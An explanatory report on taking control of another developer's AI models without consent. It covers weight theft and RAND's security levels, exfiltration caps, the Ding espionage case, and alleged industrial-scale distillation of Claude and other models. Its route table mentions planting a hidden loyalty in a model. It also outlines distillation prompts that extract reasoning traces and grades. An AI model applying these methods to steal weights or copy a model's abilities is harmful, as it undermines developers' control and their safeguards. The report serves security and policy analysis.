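# Taking Control of Another Developer's AI Systems Without Its Consent

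## What it means to control an AI system without its developer's consent

The companies that develop the most capable AI models normally decide who may use them, for what purposes, and when to withdraw them. Others can gain some or all of that control without the company's consent. A thief can copy a model's files; a buyer can take over the company; a supplier can exploit its control over the machines the model runs on; a government can issue orders; an intruder can break into a running system. Specialists in computer security, company law and national security have each studied part of this, but they do not all mean the same thing by control. How much control someone gains in any of these ways depends on what an AI system consists of.

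### Weights, computing power and deployments

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, programs that pass data through layers of simple, connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a *weight*. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, at 2.8 trillion parameters (the weights and some related numbers). At one byte per parameter, that comes to 2.8 terabytes, which a portable hard drive can hold.

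The developer sets a model's weights through *training*, feeding the network examples while an algorithm adjusts the connections whenever the output is wrong. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes two main stages. Pre-training gives the model its general knowledge and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses. Much of post-training is *fine-tuning*, or further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples.

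*Computing power* means the chips and the software and data centres that support them. A developer needs it to train a model and to answer each question put to the model, but training costs far more than answering a question. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and an estimate of less than half a cent for running such a model through a thousand tokens (pieces of words; a thousand make about 750 words). At that price, the money spent on training would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. These figures are old, and Bengio and colleagues now put the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. Weights are still worth taking because running a model costs so much less than making one.

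A file of model weights does nothing until someone loads it onto chips. People use a model through a *deployment*, which is a running copy together with its servers, accounts and usage rules. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. Someone can take over a deployment without seeing the weights, or take a copy of the weights without affecting the deployment.

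Unlike a car, model weights can be stolen without depriving their owner of them. The thief copies the file, and the developer keeps the original and goes on serving its customers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains this difference using two economic terms. A good is *rival* if one person's use of it interferes with another's, and *excludable* if its holder can keep other people from using it. Chips are both, because a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another at the same time, and whoever possesses it can disconnect everyone else. Published information is close to being neither, since each further copy costs almost nothing and deleting the original leaves the copies intact. The paper grades a trained model's excludability as medium, below that of chips and above that of algorithms. That seems about right, since a developer can keep a model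 exclusive only while it controls every copy.

The copier faces some obstacles. RAND points out that terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a few pages of text. To run the model, the copier also needs suitable chips and knowledge of its architecture, the plan of layers into which the weights fit, although the copier might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Once the model is running, however, outsiders would struggle to find the machines it runs on, because one copy needs far less computing power than training does.

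### The four powers

Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by adjusting or halting it. This definition suits one of their main concerns, AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control. To determine which people hold a model, it is more useful to divide control into four powers.

- The power to *run* a model is the ability to set it to work on tasks of one's own choosing.
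- The power to *change* it covers further training, which alters the weights, and also edits to the instructions and filters around them.
- The power to *stop* it is the ability to end a running copy or withdraw it from use.
- The power to *exclude* is the ability to keep other people from doing any of these things.

Developers already give outsiders different degrees of control over running and changing their models. Some models are closed to outsiders altogether. Others are available through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, and some let anyone download the weights. A customer without the weights can run the model only for as long as the developer allows it. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on search tools that an organisation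 can run for itself, lists the provider's prices, terms, permitted uses and willingness to keep providing the service as things such a customer depends on.

Different organisations can hold the four powers. For example, a developer might rent its chips from a cloud company, license its best model to a software firm, and need a government's permission to sell abroad. The software firm can run the model, but if the licence allows nothing more, only the developer can change it. The government partly decides whom to exclude. The cloud company can stop the model by disconnecting the servers, even if encryption prevents it from reading the weights. Companies that can shut a model down in this way often also guard its weights. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes four roles they can play: securing customers' intellectual property, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing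 rules against those who break them.

A group can also hold a power over an AI system that none of its members holds alone. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) deals with models that many participants train and run together, with no participant ever holding the complete weights. The group can sell access and turn away anyone who does not pay. If one participant assembles the full model, that participant can run it outside the group, and the group loses its power to exclude people from using it.

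Copying a model's weights affects the power to exclude others differently from the powers to run and change the model. Someone who steals a copy can run and change it, and the owner can still run and change the original. But neither can now keep the model from everyone else, because each controls access only to their own copy and the other may pass theirs on. The theft destroys the owner's power to exclude others rather than transferring it to the thief. The power to stop the model is similarly limited, because a person can stop only the copies within reach. Being able to stop one deployment is a far weaker power than being able to stop every copy.

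### Whose consent counts

A company can agree to something only through people with the authority to bind it. In most companies, a board of directors runs the business or supervises those who do, while the shareholders elect the board and vote on the largest decisions, such as a sale. Some AI developers also have a trust or foundation with the power to appoint directors. The *governing body* for a decision is whichever of these has the right to make it under the law and the company's own rules. This can vary by decision. For example, a board may be free to license a model but need the shareholders' approval to sell the company. A hostile bid is an offer to buy a company that is opposed by the company's board. If the shareholders have the final decision and sell voluntarily, the company has still consented.

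*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal control, meaning ownership, jurisdiction and rights of access, from operational control, the practical ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and carry them out. The four powers are operational, and the governing body's authority is legal. The problem arises when somebody gains operational control without being granted it by those who hold legal control.

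A grant of control counts as consent only if the developer's governing body makes it freely. A workable test is whether the body could have refused and kept everything it already had a right to. A buyer who offers a high price passes, because a board that declines is no worse off than before. A supplier who threatens to break its contract unless the board signs fails, as does an official who threatens to ruin the company. Signatures and minutes do not make the board's consent valid in those cases. Deceit also invalidates consent, because a board that does not know what it is giving away has not agreed to give it.

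Under this test, consent given under hard bargaining is still free. A cloud company that declines to renew an agreement when it ends takes nothing the developer had a right to, however badly the refusal hurts. The test doesn't treat dependence alone as making consent unfree, because then hardly any agreement in the industry would be free, and the test could no longer distinguish a contract from a seizure. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* documents that a handful of firms dominate the design of AI chips, their manufacture and the cloud services that rent them out. Some readers will find the test too lenient, since a developer with only one possible supplier may have no more real choice than one whose supplier breaks its word.

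A developer can also consent in advance. If its governing body agrees today to what a partner may do for the next ten years, that consent holds even if the two fall out in the third year. The consent covers only what the agreement allows, so a licence to run a model does not include consent to retrain it, and the consent ends when the licence expires.

When a board has left a type of decision to its chief executive, the chief executive's agreement is the governing body's own consent, given in advance. If the board has refused, or has kept the decision for itself, the chief executive's agreement is not consent. A contract the chief executive signs without the board's consent may still bind the company in court, because the law often protects outsiders who relied in good faith on the apparent authority of the person in charge. If the board agrees to a deal over the chief executive's protests,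 there is consent.

### The working definition and six cases

*Unilateral acquisition* means gaining one or more of the four powers over another developer's model without the free consent of that developer's governing body. The definition does not depend on motive or legality, so an acquisition can be lawful, or even right, and still be unilateral. The model must be the other developer's own, so a rival that independently builds an equally capable model has not made a unilateral acquisition.

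The clearest case is the theft of a copy of a model. Without the owner's consent, the thief can run the model and change it, including by training away its refusals. This counts as taking control even though the owner still has the original, because the definition depends on what the taker gained. A thief without suitable chips cannot run the model yet, but can give the file to someone who has them.

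A partner that still holds a valid licence after falling out with the developer does not meet the definition. The developer may bitterly regret the licence and have no means of stopping the partner. In everyday speech it has lost control of its model, but it gave up that control by agreement. If later regret could undo consent, a partner under any long contract would count as having seized the model as soon as relations soured. The partner does meet the definition once it goes beyond the terms, for instance by training the model further under a licence that allowed only its use.

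*A cloud host that can switch a model off but not use it* has the power to stop one deployment. The developer accepted this when it chose to run its model on another company's machines, and the contract usually lists the grounds on which the host may cut service, such as unpaid bills or illegal use. Having this power, or using it on those grounds, is therefore not unilateral acquisition. But a host that breaches the contract by cutting service for its own reasons has taken the power to stop the model at will, which meets the definition. This power matters less if the developer has a copy of the weights elsewhere and can get chips from another supplier, because it can then run the model again.

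*A user of openly released weights* falls outside this idea because the developer fully consents, even though control passes to strangers on a larger scale than in any other case. An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone may download. The downloader can run the model, retrain it and strip out its safeguards, and the developer can do nothing about it afterwards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate this with two OpenAI models. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI returned to an earlier version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Axios, in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objects that developers who release weights can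 no longer revoke access or update safeguards, while supporters value open models precisely because no single company controls who uses them.

On either view, the governing body chose the release, so the downloader has acquired nothing unilaterally. The developer has given up the power to exclude others, and no one else has gained it. The downloader's control is also less complete than it may look. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that a developer can publish weights but withhold the data, computing power and documentation that produced them, which leaves users able to adapt the model but not to rebuild it from scratch. Some open-weight models have licences that restrict their use, and a company that runs one in breach of its licence does fall within the wording of the definition. This matters little, because the developer had already given up exclusive control,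 but a definition broad enough to cover the serious cases will cover this one too.

A state order limiting who may use a model meets the definition, even if the officials who issue it never run the model or see its weights, because it gives them part of the power to exclude and the developer has not consented. General rules can be distinguished from control of a particular system, so not every regulation counts as a taking. A law that forbids all companies to sell certain products to children leaves each company in charge of its products within known limits, whereas an order that requires an official's permission for each release of a named model transfers the decision to the official. The US directive of June 2026 that Woodward and Rogoyski examine was of the second type, since it required a licence before the developer could provide either of two models to any foreign person.

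*A board that sells under threat* transfers all four powers at once, with every document in order. The sale is still unilateral acquisition under the test of free consent, and it is the most complete form because the new owner also gets the original weights, the accounts and the staff. The coercion is hard to recognise from outside. A board that sells because a minister has threatened to close the company signs the same papers as one that has run out of money, and both may have reasons to describe the sale as voluntary.

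### The routes

An owner has to consider both what the taker gains and whether the owner can notice and respond. How well the owner can respond depends on the route. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, intruders on an owner's own chips are easy to expel once the owner has detected them. Nobody can expel a thief from a copy on the thief's own machines. The routes that can give a taker all four powers run through the company's own institutions or the state, so the governing body can mostly see them being used. The routes that an owner might miss tend to give the taker the powers to run or change a model, but not the power to keep the owner out.

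Two of the routes below, distillation and hiring a developer's staff, fall outside the definition because they give no power over the original model. Their results can still come close to those of an acquisition. Distillation means training one model on another's answers so that it acquires similar abilities. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a company can keep in one guarded place, with the know-how behind them, which is scattered through code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

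| Route | Powers over the model | Would the owner notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing the weights | Run and change the copy; the owner can no longer exclude | Perhaps not: the original stays in place, though a very large transfer may show |
| Distillation | None over the original; all four over the imitation | Only if the copier's questions stand out from ordinary use |
| Buying the company or winning control of its board | All four | Yes |
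| Hiring its staff | None over the original; know-how for building another | The departures, yes; what the staff take with them, often not |
| Using a partner's licence | Run, and sometimes change, as the terms allow | Yes for the licence; use beyond its terms may stay hidden |
| Cutting off cloud service or other supplies | Stop, for the deployments that depend on the supplier | Yes, at once |
| State order | Exclude or stop; all four if the state takes the model over | Yes |
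| Breaking into a running deployment | Run, and sometimes change or stop, until the owner expels the intruder | Often only after some time |
| Planting a secret loyalty (a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group) | Change, and through it a hold over copies that the owner runs | Not if it works as its maker intends |
| Downloading openly released weights (for comparison; the owner consents) | Run and change; nobody can exclude | The owner made the release, but cannot follow what users do with it |

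## Stealing the weights

A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of its weights, so its defences have to prevent the theft. How strong those defences need to be depends on who is trying to steal the weights.

### Who might steal weights, and how

Criminals could sell stolen weights, demand a ransom for keeping them private, or run the model without the filters that stop it from helping with fraud. An employee might take a copy for money, out of resentment, or because they believe everyone should have it. A rival company would save the cost of training. A state might want the model for its intelligence service, its armed forces or its own industry. These groups can also work together. For example, an intelligence service can recruit an employee, and a company can buy files from a criminal without asking where they came from.

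For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 methods of attack in nine classes. Four of the classes are ordinary digital break-ins. Attackers can exploit software flaws to run their own code on the developer's machines, log in with stolen credentials, break the access controls, or bypass them, for instance by finding a poorly guarded second copy of the weights. A fifth class covers attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with machine-learning software before a developer installs it. RAND also puts distillation in this class, although it produces an imitation of the model rather than a copy of the weights. The other four classes are eavesdropping on equipment and networks, getting into the building by stealth or force, corrupting a supplier's products, and bribing, blackmailing or planting staff.

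RAND reports that attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. A developer can't make up for a gap in one area of security by spending more on another. For example, strong passwords won't stop a bribed engineer from stealing the weights.

The experts also scored how likely each kind of attacker would be to succeed with each method against an average technology company. These scores are informed guesses. The experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but disagreed much more about states, so the scores for states are the least reliable. They judged eight of the methods infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against those eight.

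### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale sorts defences by the attackers they should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Two-step login, logs of who opened sensitive files, a reputable cloud provider |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, a record of every copy, outside security reviews |
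| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Narrow software interfaces to the weights, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights that are not serving customers, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

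The same intelligence agency can be the attacker at SL4 and at SL5. SL4 is for standard operations, which the most capable states can carry out more than a hundred times a year, while SL5 is for the handful of operations they prioritize. A developer may therefore need a higher level because its model has become more valuable, even if its attackers have not become more capable.

A security level is also a judgement about likelihood. RAND defines SL3 as security that can "likely" stop its attackers, and SL5 only as security that someone could plausibly claim is likely to stop them. The experts agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state making its greatest effort.

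In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a US think tank) has since published an essay in which researchers from the RAND study propose a national sprint towards it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a facility for running models, which engineers could build today with proven technology. Its design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let information flow in only one direction. These centres would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. A company that serves millions of customers and updates its software every week could not easily work this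 way.

### What developers promise

Bengio and colleagues report that some developers promise security that would stop criminal syndicates and insiders, while others make no public commitment. That level of security corresponds to SL3. According to a later RAND study, which covers know-how rather than weights, most leading developers might already be taking the measures at the lower security levels.

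Developers make these promises in safety frameworks, which set out how a company will manage the gravest risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On measures for reducing risk, which include controls against model theft, the median company scored 21%. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54%. A low score shows only that a company has promised little in writing, and its actual security may be better or worse.

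The wording of the frameworks also leaves companies free to change course. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to important decisions. Several companies also measure the risk they create against what competitors are doing, so standards could fall across the industry without any company violating its framework. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but it remains unclear what counts as a violation, and vague wording makes a framework hard to violate.

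The best public indication of the level developers have reached comes from two unnamed people, who place OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or slightly below. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek summary of a Financial Times report of December 2026, cites them. Their word is weak evidence for a rating that depends on hundreds of technical details, but in Newsit's account neither company disputes it. Anthropic acknowledges that it needs to invest more against advanced state threats, and OpenAI replies that it has many layers of protection and uses AI in them. If the rating is right, both companies could probably stop a criminal gang, or come close to it, but could not count on stopping the routine operations of a capable intelligence agency.

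### How developers protect weights

The simplest defence is to keep few copies of the weights. Developers need copies where they train a model, where researchers experiment on it, where staff use it, where it handles customers' requests, and sometimes on a customer's premises. Each copy needs its own protection, and thieves will choose the least protected one. At SL2 a developer tracks all its copies, and at SL3 it manages their storage centrally.

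RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or unworkable. The developer can avoid much of this conflict by letting people use the weights without being able to read them. Researchers who want to test or fine-tune a model rarely need to see the weights themselves. The developer can provide a small program that accepts a researcher's instructions, runs the model and returns only the results. The less code this program contains, the fewer flaws an intruder can find.

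*Confidential computing* protects weights while the model is running. Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them, and an intruder on the machine could then copy them. With confidential computing, the hardware decrypts data only inside a sealed area that neither the rest of the machine nor its operator can read. The hardware can also prove which software is running inside, so the developer can give the decryption key only to software it has approved.

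RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was the next step, though the technology was not yet ready for commercial use. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research what the field most needed. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights ranked eighth. Several members of the research team work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers, and they disclose that the company could profit from some of their recommendations.

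A breach in November 2026 showed a limit of confidential computing. NEAR AI, which runs models for customers inside such sealed areas, was using SGLang, an open-source program that runs language models. According to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026), an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang to run code on one server and could have watched customers' requests, including confidential ones, as the server processed them. NEAR AI said the technology protects data from whoever operates the machine, but not from a flaw in software inside the sealed area. The account does not suggest that the attacker took any weights. But the program that answers customers also has to read the weights, so sealing them in with faulty software leaves them open to the same kind of attack.

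Technical measures do less against insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks for a company that has reached only SL2. At SL3, a company runs a programme to detect insider threats and requires several people to approve sensitive operations, so a spy would have to recruit more than one of them. At SL4, it also tests employees' integrity from time to time and vets its investors. Gekker and colleagues want a form of personnel vetting adapted to sensitive AI work, and they argue that private developers face state threats no company can handle alone. Governments hold classified intelligence about those threats that companies mostly lack.

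Vetting slows hiring and may exclude good researchers, and a workplace where colleagues watch one another is less pleasant and probably less inventive. RAND's experts argued most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture.

### The defender's sum

A developer can also exploit the size of the file. The time needed to send a file is its size divided by the transfer rate. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second, the transfer takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, so a thief who started in the evening would finish before the staff returned in the morning.

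If the developer caps outgoing data at 100 gigabytes a day, the same file would take 20 days to steal, even if the thief used the entire allowance, leaving nothing for customers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that compression shortens the transfer, so a developer cannot treat 20 days as a guaranteed minimum.

Slowing the transfer gives the developer more chances to notice it. Suppose the developer has a 10% chance of spotting the transfer on any given day, independent of other days. A thief who needs 4.4 hours escapes notice about 98% of the time, but one who needs 20 days does so only about 12% of the time (0.9 to the 20th power). Halving the cap doubles the transfer time to 40 days and cuts the thief's chance of success to about 1.5%. The 10% is only an illustration, and real chances vary with the thief's skill. If the developer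 has no chance of noticing, the cap only delays the theft.

Whether such a cap is practical depends on what the developer sells. At about six bytes per English word, 100 gigabytes a day allows roughly 17 billion words, enough for many text services, though not the largest. Images, sound and video take up far more space. RAND's experts had a heated debate about limits of this kind, with some calling them extremely useful and nearly harmless to customers, and others calling them ineffective and very costly. They may have disagreed partly because they had different products in mind.

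The cap also has to be hard to remove. An intruder who controls the server's software could lift a limit set in that software, so RAND's SL4 requires hardware to enforce it. A network limit doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk, so developers also need guards, searches and a ban on personal devices near the machines.

### What a thief still lacks

Loading stolen weights takes little equipment. Eight chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each, the capacity of Nvidia's B300, could barely hold a 2-terabyte model. That would be enough for a criminal group that wanted help with hacking. A thief would need a data centre full of such chips to serve millions of people or run thousands of copies on research, and few organisations other than large companies and states have one. A lack of computing power therefore limits what most thieves can do with a stolen model, but they could still do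 harm with it.

The thief also lacks the developer's software for running the model, which spreads it over many chips, connects it to search engines and other tools, and keeps it running when machines fail. Open-source programs can replace some of this, but a model with an unusual architecture may need special software, which a competent team could write given time.

The people who made the model are harder to replace. The weights result from thousands of decisions about data, architecture and training, most of which the file does not record. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal such know-how and warn that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of it. A thief with only the weights can study and adapt the model but would struggle to build its successor. Also having a source among the staff would make that much easier.

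A stolen model loses value as the developer releases better ones, unless the thief can improve it independently. This matters a great deal to a company that wants to sell the best model on the market, but much less to someone who wants one particular dangerous ability, because a model that can help build a weapon can still do so after a better one comes out.

### The public record

By December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of weights from a leading developer, according to Bengio and colleagues. RAND's 2024 study counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both findings can be true if "theft" means a break-in rather than a leak. Meta and Mistral had each given outsiders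 access to their model, and the weights spread from there. The leaks still count as unilateral acquisition because neither developer had agreed to them.

Around 1 October 2026, news outlets reported that Ro Khanna, a Democratic US representative from California, had written to five AI developers. Such letters can press companies to disclose more, but they are not evidence of theft.

The nearest thing to a weight theft since then is a pair of breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which hosts other firms' models and has more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that a financially motivated criminal group carried out the first, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October, and took billing details and the digital keys that let people and programs into accounts. Later that month, attackers broke into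 another company's cloud and through it reached the Fireworks research machines hosted there. The stolen material included datasets and other AI-related data.

The attackers may have taken weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, reports that in some cases they gained access to partially created AI models. Access does not prove that they copied any model, and unfinished models belonging to a host's customers are far less valuable than a leading developer's best system. The workplace software company Notion found that the breaches had affected some of its customers, although the October intruders had entered through Fireworks and, in the second case, through Fireworks' own supplier. A developer that sends its weights to an outside host likewise depends on the security of companies it may never have dealt with.

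### Computer crime, trade secrets and the Ding case

One of the two main ways US prosecutors can charge someone who steals weights is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to obtain information by breaking into a computer. The act is easier to use against an outside hacker than against an employee. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people do not violate the act's ban on exceeding authorised access merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. An engineer whose job includes access to the weights may therefore be able to copy them without committing this crime.

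Trade-secret law fills much of that gap. A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. This definition fits closely guarded weights well but excludes openly released ones, and a developer that is careless about security weakens its own case. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 punishes theft of a trade secret with up to 10 years in prison. If the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, the crime is economic espionage, with a maximum of 15 years. Since 2016, the owner has also been able to sue in federal court for damages and an order against further use of the secret.

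The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019, is the best-known application of this law to AI. San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* describes the stolen material as more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. The material did not include weights. Ding uploaded the files to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, he had an intern use his identity card to make it look as if he was at the office while he was in China.

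On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions. He ruled that the evidence could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding did not apply to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai until late 2023, months after the uploads the court had to consider.

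The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for such a systematic theft. Ding also received two years of supervised release and was ordered to pay more than $189,000. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.

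This outcome could either deter or encourage an employee tempted to copy files. Ding lost his career and his liberty, but he served far less than the maximum sentence, and Google's controls failed to stop him for roughly a year. The case also shows how hard it is to prove a link to a foreign state, even when the defendant has courted its officials and investors. Prosecutors have to establish what the defendant knew at the time, and intelligence services usually make sure their sources know little.

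The law can do more to deter a company. A company that sold a stolen model would have customers, bank accounts and executives within reach of a court. The owner could sue for damages and get an order stopping the sales, which would remove the reason for the theft. Many employees would have to know where the model came from, and any of them could report it. A company that only studied the weights in private would be much harder to catch.

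A state that steals weights has less to fear from legal action. US trade-secret law covers acts abroad if part of the offence took place in the United States, but a court still needs a defendant. Ding stood trial because he lived and worked in the United States. Governments rarely hand over their own intelligence officers, and a foreign state generally has immunity in US courts. A state can also use a stolen model in secret, without selling anything.

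Governments therefore turn to other penalties against people and companies abroad. In October 2026 the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions can cut a company off from American banks and suppliers without a trial. They are a serious threat to a business that trades internationally, but much less of one to a government that expects a stolen model to be worth more than the companies it loses. The leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring state theft and sabotage as most important, ahead of every technical defence.

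## Copying a model's abilities through its answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, requires no access to the weights, so storing them securely doesn't prevent it. The copier collects only the answers the developer sends to its customers. In 2026, US developers and officials accused Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale, and some of the accusers call it theft.

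### How distillation works

Engineers call the model being copied the *teacher* and the model trained on its answers the *student*. The copier writes questions about whatever the student does badly, sends them to the teacher and collects the answers. After discarding the wrong or useless ones, the copier fine-tunes the student on the rest until its answers resemble the teacher's. The copier then tests the student and writes more questions about whatever it still does badly.

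The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a small case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The answers improved a model that already had 72 billion parameters and general training.

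A student can learn from a teacher's reasoning and grades as well as its answers. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and a student learns more from this *reasoning trace* than from the result alone, so developers often hide the full trace. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that asked its model, Claude, to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that a student could learn by trial and error with Claude's grades as its reward.

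Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. Both use the same technique, and the difference is whether the teacher's owner agreed.

### A second model instead of a stolen one

The copier gains all four powers over the student but none over the teacher. A fraudulent account lets its holder run the teacher, but only on the developer's servers and only until the developer closes the account. That access comes from the fraud, and a copier with an honest account would get the same answers.

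After distillation, unlike after a theft of the weights, the developer still controls who can use the original model, because nobody else has a copy to hand out. But that control is worth less, because customers whom the developer turns away or charges too much can go to a similar model that the copier sells cheaply or releases for anyone to download.

Distillation also requires more of the copier than theft does. The copier needs a capable student model to start from, chips, and staff who know how to train it. In return, the copier gets a model of the size it chose, which it understands and can keep improving.

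### The allegations

OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives committee on competition with China on 12 February 2026, according to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to that committee. Google's security researchers reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests against Gemini, Google's family of models. Just Security notes that the researchers had seen such attempts increase over the preceding year.

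Anthropic published the most detailed accusation on 23 February. It said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounts for less than 1% of that total. OpenAI had made similar accusations, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) lists the same three companies among those the two developers blamed.

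Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It says the copiers therefore went through resellers that spread requests over thousands of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

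The limit on outgoing data that slows the theft of model weights would hardly have mattered here. If each of the 16 million exchanges returned 1,000 tokens, the answers would total about 12 billion words, or 72 gigabytes, which could be sent in less than a day under a cap of 100 gigabytes a day. Anthropic instead looks for patterns, such as tens of thousands of near-identical prompts about one narrow skill from accounts that share payment methods and timing.

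Anthropic's later figures are larger. In June, Tom's Hardware reported a letter in which Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. By September, Anthropic was attributing over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The two periods overlap but the totals differ fivefold, so the count evidently depends heavily on the dates chosen and on which accounts Anthropic attributes to the company. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations through Claude, some containing sensitive information, and kept the responses as training data.

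On 8 September the NSA (the US electronic intelligence agency), the FBI and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) accused six companies of this kind of copying in a joint advisory. The entries below draw on The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

| Company | What the agencies allege |
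|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges from mid-2025, with 18 US models, to train its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen |
| MiniMax | Extracting reasoning traces and material for trial-and-error training |
| StepFun | Taking reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
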